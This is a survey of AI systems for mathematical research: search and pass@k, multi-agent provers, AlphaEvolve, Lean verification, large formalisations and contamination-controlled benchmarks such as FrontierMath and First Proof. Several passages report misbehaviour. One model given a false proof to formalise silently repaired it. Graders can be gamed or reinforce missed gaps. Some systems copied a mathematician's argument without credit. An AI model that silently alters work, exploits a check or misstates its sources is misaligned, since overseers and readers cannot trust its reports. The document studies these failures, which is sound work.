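The simplest way to spend more computing power is to start again from scratch. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, ten independent attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63%, and 500 give 99.3%. A model that fails on almost every attempt can therefore be very useful if there is a way to identify the attempts that worked.

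For a set of problems, pass@k is the share solved at least once in k attempts, and it can't be calculated by putting the average p into the formula. Polu and colleagues' best model solved 29.6% of the competition mathematics problems in a test set on a single attempt, 34.5% in eight attempts and 36.6% in 64. If every problem had had the same 29.6% chance of being solved, the model would have solved 94% of them in eight attempts. Some of the problems were easy for the model, and its chance of success on most of the rest was close to zero.

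Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, found the same limit with a later prover. Using a simple search, it solved 59.2% of the same kind of problems with 64 attempts each and 59.4% with 256. In training, the researchers spent more than 21,000 days of processor time on about 82,000 statements, and 98.5% of that time went to statements the system never proved or disproved. Changing the search helped more than adding attempts. When a critic guided half of the 256 attempts, the prover solved 65.9%. Proofs found during training averaged 1.66 steps with the simple search and 4.44 with the critic.

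More attempts also stop helping when nobody can tell which one is right. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and a verifier passes every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones. It would pass 10 correct proofs and about 50 wrong ones out of 1,000 attempts, and making ten times as many attempts would not change that ratio.

### One long attempt or eight short ones

A budget can go to many short attempts or to a few long ones. The formula for pass@k treats every attempt as a fresh start, but a model that is halfway through a good proof has something to lose by starting again. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, therefore divided a solution into two parts, finding a strategy and carrying it out. They measured computing power in blocks of 200,000 tokens and gave the chance of solving a problem within K blocks as

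> s(K) = the sum, for k from 1 to K, of α(1 − α)^(k−1) × ε(K − k + 1)

Here α is the chance that the model finds a workable strategy in any one block, if it has not already found one, and ε(m) is the chance that it completes the proof within m blocks, counting the block in which it found the strategy.

If the model can always complete a proof in the block where it finds the strategy, this reduces to the formula for pass@k, and it makes no difference how the budget is divided. Otherwise the division can matter a great deal. Suppose α is 5%, and the model completes the proof in the same block one time in five and otherwise in the next. Eight separate one-block attempts then have a 7.7% chance of solving the problem, while a single eight-block attempt has a 31% chance.

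To see which case applies to real models, the researchers ran four of them on 57 hard Olympiad-style problems, three times each, dividing eight blocks in different ways. In separate runs, they gave the models a hint of at most 25 words stating the main idea of a proof. With the hint, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs within the first block. Its difficulty at this level was therefore almost entirely in finding the idea, and the simple formula predicted its results well. Claude Opus 4.8 gained more from extra time to carry out an idea. For its longest attempts, predictions based on short runs alone were typically off by about seven solved attempts out of 171, while predictions that also used the hint runs were off by about three.

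Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the proofs, and a panel of Olympiad medallists agreed with it on 48 of the 50 they checked. The result for GPT-5.5 fits the earlier example of a 50-step proof with 48 routine steps and two hard ones. If a 25-word hint can remove most of the difficulty, the number of steps was not the main obstacle. It is less clear whether this holds for research problems, because their solutions may need many separate ideas and nobody can write the hint in advance.

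### Teams that share results

In a very long attempt, the model has to keep track of everything it has done so far, and models reason less reliably when irrelevant material fills their context. Running several agents on one problem leaves each with less to track, but one agent may build on another's mistake.

*Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that deals with this by sharing only results that have passed a check. A main agent plans the work and gives each of three to nine worker agents a task, such as proving a lemma or looking for a counterexample. Workers submit each claim and its proof to a verifier, a fresh instance of a language model with no memory of earlier submissions. If the verifier accepts the proof, the software adds the claim to a shared graph, with links to the facts that the proof used. Other workers can then look up only the few facts they need. If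 a fact later turns out to be wrong, the software removes it along with everything that depends on it. Plans and dead ends go into a separate memory, so that workers don't repeat one another's failures.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares Danus to a research group of junior students with an administrator and an outside expert. Danus takes its workers and verifier from an earlier system, Rethlas, which the paper compares to one mathematician with a referee.

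On a problem about matroids, abstract structures that generalise the idea of independent vectors, the graph grew to 3,157 facts. The longest chain of dependence had 54 links, so checking each fact mattered as much as it did in the earlier 50-step example. Much of the graph went unused in the final proof. One whole cluster of facts depended on assumptions that turned out to be unnecessary.

The verifier is much weaker than Lean, but Liu and colleagues found that it rarely accepted a bad proof. When it did, the proof skipped steps or relied on a published result that was wrong. The researchers were more worried about the write-up, because turning a graph of correct facts into a paper means adding connecting arguments that nobody has checked. Danus therefore sends the finished draft back through the verifier.

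The evidence for Danus is six case studies in which mathematicians worked with the system and could redirect it at any time. The main agent also consulted a stronger model, GPT-5.5-pro, up to once an hour. The case studies show that such a team can build long proofs, but not how much of the success came from sharing facts rather than from the strength of the models and the help of the mathematicians. Danus also uses far fewer agents than the roughly 10,000 that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026.

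### Evolving programs

Some problems require finding an object rather than a proof, and a computer can measure how good each candidate is. In the card game Set, for example, three cards form a "set" if, on each of four features, they are all alike or all different. At most 20 of the 81 cards can lie on the table without a set among them. Mathematicians call a collection with no sets a cap set. They also study cap sets with more than four features, where the largest possible size soon becomes unknown.

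FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, used a language model to write short programs that build cap sets and a second program to score the results. In some cases it found larger cap sets than any previously known, including one of 512 cards for eight features. It did not determine how large cap sets can get in general, so Chen and Jiang overstate the result when they credit it with solving the cap set problem.

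AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends the method to longer programs. The user supplies a starting program and another program that scores its output. The software then repeatedly picks some of the best programs so far, shows them to a Gemini model, and has the model propose changes. It runs each changed program, scores the output, and keeps the programs that score well for later rounds. It also keeps a variety of programs so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.

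AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, and reported that it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and found a better one in about 20%.

Searching for programs makes the space more manageable because a short program can describe a large object. A list of 512 cards with eight features each contains 4,096 entries, but a program of a few dozen lines may generate all of them. Good constructions often have a pattern, and a short program is a natural way to express it.

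The method suits problems in which scoring is quick and a slightly better candidate gets a slightly better score, such as packing shapes into a box or speeding up software. It doesn't suit most proofs, because there is no reliable way to score half a proof. AlphaEvolve also can't show that a construction is the best possible. It might find 20 cards without a set, but however long it ran, it would not prove that 21 are impossible.

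### What the laboratories have not published

AlphaProof, from 2024, is the best documented of the strong systems. Outsiders know the general methods behind later systems but not the details. When Sequoia Capital interviewed OpenAI's Olympiad team, Brown confirmed that the model had used several agents in parallel but said the team probably couldn't go into much detail about the exact techniques. Danus is open source, but its workers run on OpenAI's Codex and its main agent on Anthropic's Claude, so the part that proposes the steps is still secret.

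It is therefore hard to know how laboratories reward a proof in training when no program can check it, how their systems choose among thousands of parallel attempts, or how much of a given success came from a good policy rather than repetition. A company that publishes one proof may have a model that finds such proofs once in ten attempts or once in a million. At the second rate, a problem the model is ten times less likely to solve would need about ten million attempts.

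Testing time also limits the laboratories. Brown pointed out that testing a model that thinks for 1,500 hours takes 1,500 hours, or about two months. By then the developers may well have a newer model.

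## Proof checking and the supply of feedback

A model that never succeeds learns nothing from reinforcement learning. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training software subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. It then makes attempts with a positive result more probable and attempts with a negative result less probable. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, it gets 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94, and the others get about −0.06 each. If all 16 fail, every attempt gets zero and the model's weights don't change.

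A model that solves a problem one time in ten has at least one success in 81% of such groups. If it solves the problem one time in a hundred, the figure is 15%. At one time in a million, it takes about 62,500 groups, on average, to get one with a success. The third premise, that feedback is too rare to learn from, is therefore correct for a model that trains only on a problem far beyond its ability.

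Developers start with pretraining, where every token provides feedback, and then train the model on problems it can already solve some of the time. A model can improve on those and later solve a research problem for which it never received a reward. The supply of feedback depends on how many problems of suitable difficulty developers can find and how easily they can score the attempts.

### Where the rewards come from

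Problems with a definite answer are the easiest source of feedback. Every answer in the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can score millions of attempts with very little computation, and a blind guess has only a one in a thousand chance of being right. But the program checks only the final number, so a faulty argument that reaches the right answer gets full marks, and the program can't score a proof.

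Lean can, including proofs that nobody has written before. It also gives some feedback before the end, because it rejects an illegal step immediately.

Neither kind of check helps if the model always fails, so developers also need problems in a range of difficulties. AlphaProof's variants of hard problems provided that range, as did the graded inequalities that Polu and colleagues used in 2022. Sometimes problems of medium difficulty are missing, as they were for the Andrews–Curtis puzzles.

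For proofs in ordinary language, developers can train a second model as a grader. DeepSeek detailed such a method in November 2025 with its model DeepSeekMath-V2. The grader lists a proof's faults and gives it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong. A grader could learn to predict the right score while inventing the faults, so the researchers also trained a model to check that the faults were real. They rewarded the proof-writing model for high grades and for assessing its own work accurately. With a large amount of test-time compute, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems.

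Using a trained grader to train another model risks reinforcing errors that the grader misses. If the grader usually misses a certain kind of gap, proofs with that gap earn rewards, and training makes them more common.

### Why checking is usually easier than finding

Mathematicians failed for decades to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but anyone who knows some algebra can check the one that Claude found. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The P versus NP question is whether finding the answer to such a problem can be much harder than checking a certificate. Deciding whether a theorem has a Lean proof of at most a given length is roughly an NP problem. Checking a proof only requires reading that proof, but finding one may require searching through an enormous number of candidates.

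Some true statements have no such certificate. For example, proving that any 21 Set cards contain a set requires an argument that covers every choice of 21 cards.

Arguments in ordinary language can also take a great deal of work to check. In 1993 several mathematicians spent two months on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before one of them found a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, but could not certify all of it. Hales then turned to a computer check, which took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts, according to The Indian Express.

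Wrong proofs are easy to produce. After a large prize was offered for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1908, people produced 621 incorrect proofs in the first year. Language models have revived this problem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, and it withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one also invalidated the other two. Of the remaining 719 main results, 300, or about 42%, had a Lean proof. Somebody has to check the rest by reading the manuscripts or formalising them.

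Models can also formalise proofs. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Simon Willison, agents took about 88 hours to find a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations and another 17, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify it in Lean.

### What a Lean check guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, a small program called the kernel has confirmed that the theorem follows from the definitions in the code and a few axioms. The user still has to check for extra axioms and for the keyword `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a claim without proof.

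Lean itself can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a short bogus proof that Lean had marked as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since patched it. Independent checking software is good protection, because a false proof would have to get past it too.

The formal statement is usually a bigger worry. Lean's library defines 1/0 as 0 so that division always gives an answer. Lean therefore accepts a proof that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0. The proof is valid under that definition, but a mathematician would mean something else by those symbols.

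This is easy to deal with for a famous theorem about whole numbers, because the statement takes one line and is already in the community library. It is much harder for quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the pure form of the theory exists, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the official description of the problem rules out "weak existence", where a proof shows that a sequence of approximations has a limit but doesn't establish enough about that limit. But according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI’s ‘shepherds’ affirm blockbuster physics result*, the expert committee that OpenAI appointed found that the result meets the standard statements of the problem in physics and mathematics.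 This dispute is about which statement the prize requires, so running Lean again can't resolve it.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

A Lean check also doesn't show that a paper published with the code is correct. OpenAI released its September 2026 Navier–Stokes result both as a 166-page paper and as a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two, and on October 6 showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) that they do not contain the same argument.

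The study gives a school-level example of how this can happen. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean code was right, but the submitted proof was still wrong. If the only test is whether Lean accepts the code, a model can pass by repairing an argument without saying so instead of translating it.

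One of the differences in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns an operation that reverses a derivative taken in a fixed direction. To control m derivatives of the output, the paper needs bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the Lean code needs m + 5. The paper's reasoning breaks the input into waves:

- Bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the input limit a wave of frequency k to a size of about |k|^−(m+4).
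- Reversing the derivative can multiply that size by up to |k|, and taking m derivatives of the output can multiply it by |k|^m.
- This leaves |k|^−3, and in two dimensions the sum of such terms over all frequencies is finite.

The Lean proof relies on a sum of terms of size |k|^−4, so it needs one more derivative. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different formulas to bound the effect of the pressure, and they derive them differently.

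Neither difference seems to invalidate the theorem. The Lean version assumes that the input has derivatives of every order, so the extra derivative is always available. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's estimate can't cite the Lean code as proof of it. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the one in the paper. If so, the theorem holds, but the paper still needs ordinary refereeing.

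Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reported that the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the mismatch. But when the researchers directed GPT-6 Astra to each of the two passages, it described the discrepancy in about three minutes. Models may therefore be able to do much of this comparison, at least once somebody knows where to look. The study also argues that resolving ambiguity in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't estimate how often a good model will mistranslate an ordinary paper.

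Lean can certify a proof without making it any clearer, and readers also want to know why a theorem is true. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

### Eleven days for Fermat, 24 for the finite simple groups

Formalisation used to be far too slow to check most new mathematics. Two projects in 2026 changed this.

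Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and in 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a multi-year effort to formalise it. In August 2026 Anthropic completed a formalisation in 11 days, using dozens of Claude agents directed by one researcher, Tianyi Peng. The agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including about 29,500 intermediate theorems. They used about six billion tokens. The human input was mostly advice on priorities.

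The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, which shows them what is ready to prove. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving a theorem by Barry Mazur, a major ingredient of the project. They finished it that evening. Because Lean checked each piece, errors couldn't build up as they do in an unchecked 50-step proof.

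Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that a later run of 1,000 agents reproduced the result much faster, in 28.7 hours, without a researcher steering them, and that their proof was one-seventh as long. But these agents started with 47 proved lemmas from the first run and a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem. Deciding which intermediate statements to prove is a large part of the work, so the second run is weaker evidence about planning than the first.

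The classification of finite simple groups has a far longer proof. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the pieces that make up all finite groups, much as primes multiply to give the whole numbers. The theorem is that each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

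Staff at the startup Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The result has 43.1 million lines. The human team was larger than Anthropic's. The project's page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people and shows the initial blueprint they gave the agents.

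The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a published argument had a flaw and the Lean proof uses a different one. Mathematicians had missed these problems for decades, though they didn't invalidate the classification.

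Both teams started with a proof that people had already found. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks the Fermat result shows what formalisation can now do but nothing new about mathematics. The result still matters for the third premise, because models can now turn proofs in ordinary language into a form that gives exact feedback. Anthropic reports that Claude already seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas while working on new results.

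Axiom has since formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields. Mehta gives its size as 7,654 pages and about 16 million lines of code in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. New proofs in those fields can build on the formalised definitions, so they take less work to formalise.

### From formal proof to research direction

Research becomes harder to check as it moves away from formal proof. The table ranks five kinds of work, starting with the one that is easiest to check and has the most reliable checks.

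| Kind of research | How people check it | Typical time | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Lean runs the code | seconds to days | whether the statement means what it should |
| Numerical result | a program recalculates it, ideally by another method | minutes to weeks | rounding errors, or a shared mistake in the set-up |
| Informal proof | experts or other models read it | hours to years | gaps that every reader missed |
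| Physical model | physicists compare it with known results and experiments | months to decades | other models that fit the same data |
| Choice of research direction | the field sees what comes of it | years to decades | whether another direction would have led further |

The boundaries are rough, since a record-breaking arrangement of shapes is as easy to check as a formal proof, while a large simulation can be harder to check than a short informal proof. In physics, Lean can check a derivation but not whether its assumptions describe the world. Woit, in *Some Notes on AI*, considers formalisation generally irrelevant to fundamental theoretical physics, apart from some areas of mathematical physics.

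### Does ease of checking predict progress?

Models' achievements by December 2026 fit this ranking fairly well. There was strong evidence that they could do proofs and calculations, and much weaker evidence that they could build theories and choose questions.

The size of the action space can't explain this pattern, because a language model chooses from the same vocabulary of tokens at each step whether it is writing a Lean proof, a physics calculation or a research proposal.

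But part of the fit is misleading. If it takes 20 years to find out whether a research direction was good, nobody can yet know how well the models of 2026 choose research directions. The tasks that are hardest to check also tend to take longest and to have the fewest worked examples in the training data. A fairer test would change either the check or the problem and keep the other the same.

Results can differ enormously even with the same check, because a perfect check is of little use when the solver almost never produces anything that passes it. AlphaProof had Lean's feedback in every branch of mathematics but was far better at number theory than at combinatorics. Checking a solution to an Andrews–Curtis puzzle only requires carrying out the moves, yet even the longest searches by Fagan and colleagues left almost half of their puzzles unsolved.

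The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from models that did better with a weaker check. AlphaProof, using Lean, solved three of the six Olympiad problems in 2024. A year later, OpenAI's model, trained partly on tasks that are hard to verify, solved five of six without Lean. DeepSeekMath-V2 reached a similar level with a trained grader. The later systems also used newer language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checker. But if certainty of checking mattered most, a system with Lean should have kept its lead. The Navier–Stokes agents also found their proof before formalisation began.

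A check can be useful in training even if it is sometimes wrong. It has to be right often enough that good attempts earn more reward than bad ones, and hard enough to fool that the model can't get the same reward more easily by exploiting the check's mistakes. Checks on proofs in ordinary language meet that standard, since a grader can look for a specific gap or false step.

Some researchers have tried the same approach on research plans, which are much harder to grade. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel and colleagues had a model extract research goals from published papers, with a checklist for grading plans for each goal. They then trained a language model to write plans, using a fixed copy of the same model to grade them against the checklists. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. This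 suggests that developers can supply useful feedback even near the bottom of the table. But the goals came from papers people had already written, and the experts judged the plans without carrying them out.

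## Recall, recombination and problems never seen before

The claim that models only recombine what they have seen can mean either that a model can only repeat solutions from its training data, or that it can adapt known methods to new problems but can't invent a method. Three theorems about prime numbers show the difference.

Recall means reproducing a known solution. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying together any finite list of them and adding 1. The result has a prime factor, which can't be on the list because dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. Many textbooks contain this proof, so a model that writes it out demonstrates only recall.

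Recombination means applying known methods to a new problem. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying the primes on a list together and adding 1. Adding 1 doesn't work for proving that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 7 and 11 do, but we can multiply a list of such primes together, multiply the result by 4 and subtract 1. The new number is odd and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. If all its prime factors left a remainder of 1, so would their product, so at least one factor must leave a remainder of 3. That factor can't be on the list, because no prime on the list divides the new number.

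A new idea supplies something that existing methods lack. Euclid's argument shows that there are infinitely many primes, but it doesn't extend to showing that infinitely many of them end in 7. That follows from a far more general theorem that Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved in 1837. He invented functions, now called characters, that separate whole numbers by their remainders, and combined them with infinite sums.

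Even Dirichlet built on Leonhard Euler, who had already used an infinite sum to study the primes. Recombination differs from a new idea in degree, and almost any proof looks like recombination once somebody has explained it. The complaint about recall is much easier to test.

### Keeping the answers out of the training data

Contamination, the presence of a test problem or its solution in a model's training data, can be hard to spot. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which already had published solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* points out that one of the problems, number 397, was a question from China's selection test for the 2012 Olympiad team. The model may have worked out its proof from scratch, but the proof is poor evidence of that because the solution may have been in its training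 data.

Researchers have three main ways to rule out contamination. One is to alter known problems, for instance by changing the numbers, and *MatheMagic* (2025) generates changing tests for this purpose. Altered problems expose a model that has memorised an answer, but not one that has memorised the method.

Researchers can also test a model on problems written after its training ended. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes problem sets drawn each month from papers published the month before, excluding papers that mention using AI. Such a set quickly becomes outdated. *LemmaBench* (2026) warns that even expert-written problems may end up in later models' training data if anyone can download them.

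The third option is to use problems whose solutions nobody has published. This is the strongest protection against recall, but it is expensive, and a published paper may still contain the main idea of the solution.

The early evidence favoured the sceptics. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, October 2024) turned 100 schoolbook word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Most models scored lower when the numbers changed. Scores fell much further, by up to 65%, when the problems included an irrelevant remark. In one problem, somebody picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total, although their size makes no difference to it.

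*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. Human judges gave Gemini 2.5 Pro about a quarter of the marks and every other model less than 5%. Models that did well in competitions with numerical answers could not yet write proofs for problems of this kind.

Both studies were good evidence about the models of their time. Jasper Dekoninck, who worked on the second, later helped build a system that proved nine out of ten unpublished research results.

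### Olympiads and FrontierMath

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every July, worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four and scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. In 2025 OpenAI's model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five and scored 35, enough for gold. In 2026 GPT-5.6 solved all six in a single attempt, and several models reached 42 points, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*.

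The first gold-medal scores at the Olympiad came only four months after *Proof or Bluff?*. The models could not have memorised solutions to problems that didn't exist when they were trained, so these results are strong evidence against the claim that models only recall solutions. They are weaker evidence that models can produce new ideas, because the organisers choose problems that a talented teenager can solve in a few hours without university mathematics. This makes the Olympiad largely a test of recombination, though a difficult one.

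FrontierMath is a set of mostly private problems from the research group Epoch AI that go beyond school methods. The hardest level, Tier 4, is research-level. Each answer is a number or a formula, so a program can check it. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. Later that year GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in early 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% that September (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

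The last score comes from a revised Tier 4, which Epoch AI cut to 43 problems in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru. Two of those are public, and a score of 97.6% on the 41 private problems means 40 correct answers. The revision makes comparisons with earlier scores inexact, but it can't explain a rise of this size.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems, so it is reasonable to suspect that its models trained on them. If they had, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 problems that Epoch AI withheld. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro did worse, solving 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. On the easier tiers, where OpenAI has all the problems but not all the solutions, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. Either difference could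 be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra's score gives even less reason to suspect contamination, because the model got only one answer wrong and so missed at most one of the problems OpenAI had never seen.

A second set of 100 research questions gave a similar result. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) collected them around a workshop in May 2026. In its September tests of newer models, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85. By then the questions had been public for about three months, so the latest models might have been trained on them. But GPT-5.6 Sol, released on July 9, solved 90.

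Both sets share a weakness with other short-answer tests: a model can find the right number from a pattern or a few small cases without being able to prove it.

### Ten lemmas from unfinished papers

In First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, the task is to write full proofs of unpublished results. In February 2026 its eleven founders, who include the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, posted ten questions from their own research, in fields from topology to numerical linear algebra. They had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less. They encrypted the proofs and released them about a week later. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger works whose main results the founders considered beyond the AI systems of the time (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026).

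The founders first tried about 20 questions on public models and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer they hadn't known about. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best public models proved only two of the final ten, and that outsiders who connected several models together proved one more.

The companies did better with their own systems. OpenAI at first thought its unreleased model had solved six problems, but it withdrew one after reading the founders' commentary, which left five (numbers 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved six (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10), according to most of the experts consulted by Feng, Trinh and colleagues in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026), though the experts disagreed about number 8. Together the two systems solved eight of the ten problems,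 and both solved three of them.

This first round had no formal grading. In a later blind assessment, reported in *RMA* (2026), experts unanimously accepted five of Aletheia's six proofs and could not reach a conclusion on the other.

The rounds also differed in how much people helped. Google's team reported no human intervention. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it for clearer versions of some proofs after hearing from experts, and sometimes picked the best of several attempts. The five successes are good evidence that the model could produce the proofs, but weaker evidence that it could do so alone.

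Two of the questions show how hard it is to exclude recall completely. Hairer had once put a very short sketch of a proof on his homepage, and ChatGPT found the sketch and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof. Tamara Kolda had asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations, and the best public model found a faster method than hers. Kolda then searched for the method's main idea and found it in an existing paper. The model had improved on her answer by recombination, applying that idea to a problem it had never seen.

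### What the referees found

For the second round, in June 2026, First Proof ran every system itself. Each got ten new problems, one attempt and 24 hours, with no human input. About 30 specialists graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each proof. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the verdict on every submission.

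The third round followed in October. Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a system could lose points for a wrong proof but scored zero for a blank answer. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a proof counted as correct if it scored 0.5 or above.

| Round | Longest human proof | System | Proofs that held up, out of 10 |
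|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | about 5 pages | best public models | 2 |
| | | OpenAI's unreleased model | 5 |
| | | Aletheia (Google DeepMind) | 6, with experts split on one |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 |
| | | Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 |
| | | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 |
| | | Momus (Princeton) | 1 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | ProofCouncil | 9 |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
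| | | MerLean | 4 |
| | | Siege (Anthropic) | 3 |
| | | Humanize | 0 |

ProofCouncil, the system Dekoninck worked on, mainly makes repeated calls to OpenAI's models and checks the results. In June, a server failure kept it from solving a problem that two other systems solved, so its total of six may be an underestimate. Siege left five of its ten October problems blank. Humanize ran on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, and all of its proofs had major errors.

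*From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against combining the June and October rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The trend is still clearly upward. In October, each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, although the maximum length of the human proofs had risen from 8 pages to 12.

The cost of the extra software varied. In June, ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem, compared with about $12 for a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). In October, it cost $1,888 for all ten problems, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra on its own, according to First Proof (2026). Extra software also doesn't guarantee more proofs. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra as one of its two base models but solved three fewer problems than Astra did by itself, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

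The June verdicts are the most useful evidence on recombination because the contributors wrote down in advance what they thought was new about their own proofs.

Richard Schwartz supplied a problem about Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. He had recently proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, settling a conjecture from 1977. For the new problem, he asked for the same bound when the surface can be stretched and squeezed in certain ways, so a solver could not simply quote his theorem. Schwartz predicted that a good graduate student who knew his paper could do it fairly quickly, and that anyone else might need years. Three systems solved it correctly, but all three closely followed his paper, two of them down to his labels, and none properly credited him for the argument. Referees remarked that a journal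 would have rejected such a paper for plagiarism.

Another problem asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality about randomly weighted sums always holds. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov had noticed that the inequality would follow from a conjecture in a different area, the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, and they used a partial result on that conjecture to prove it for every p up to 10^-46. ProofCouncil missed this connection, although both halves of it had been published. It instead proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for most values of the form 2/k, and the result for 2/k appears to be new.

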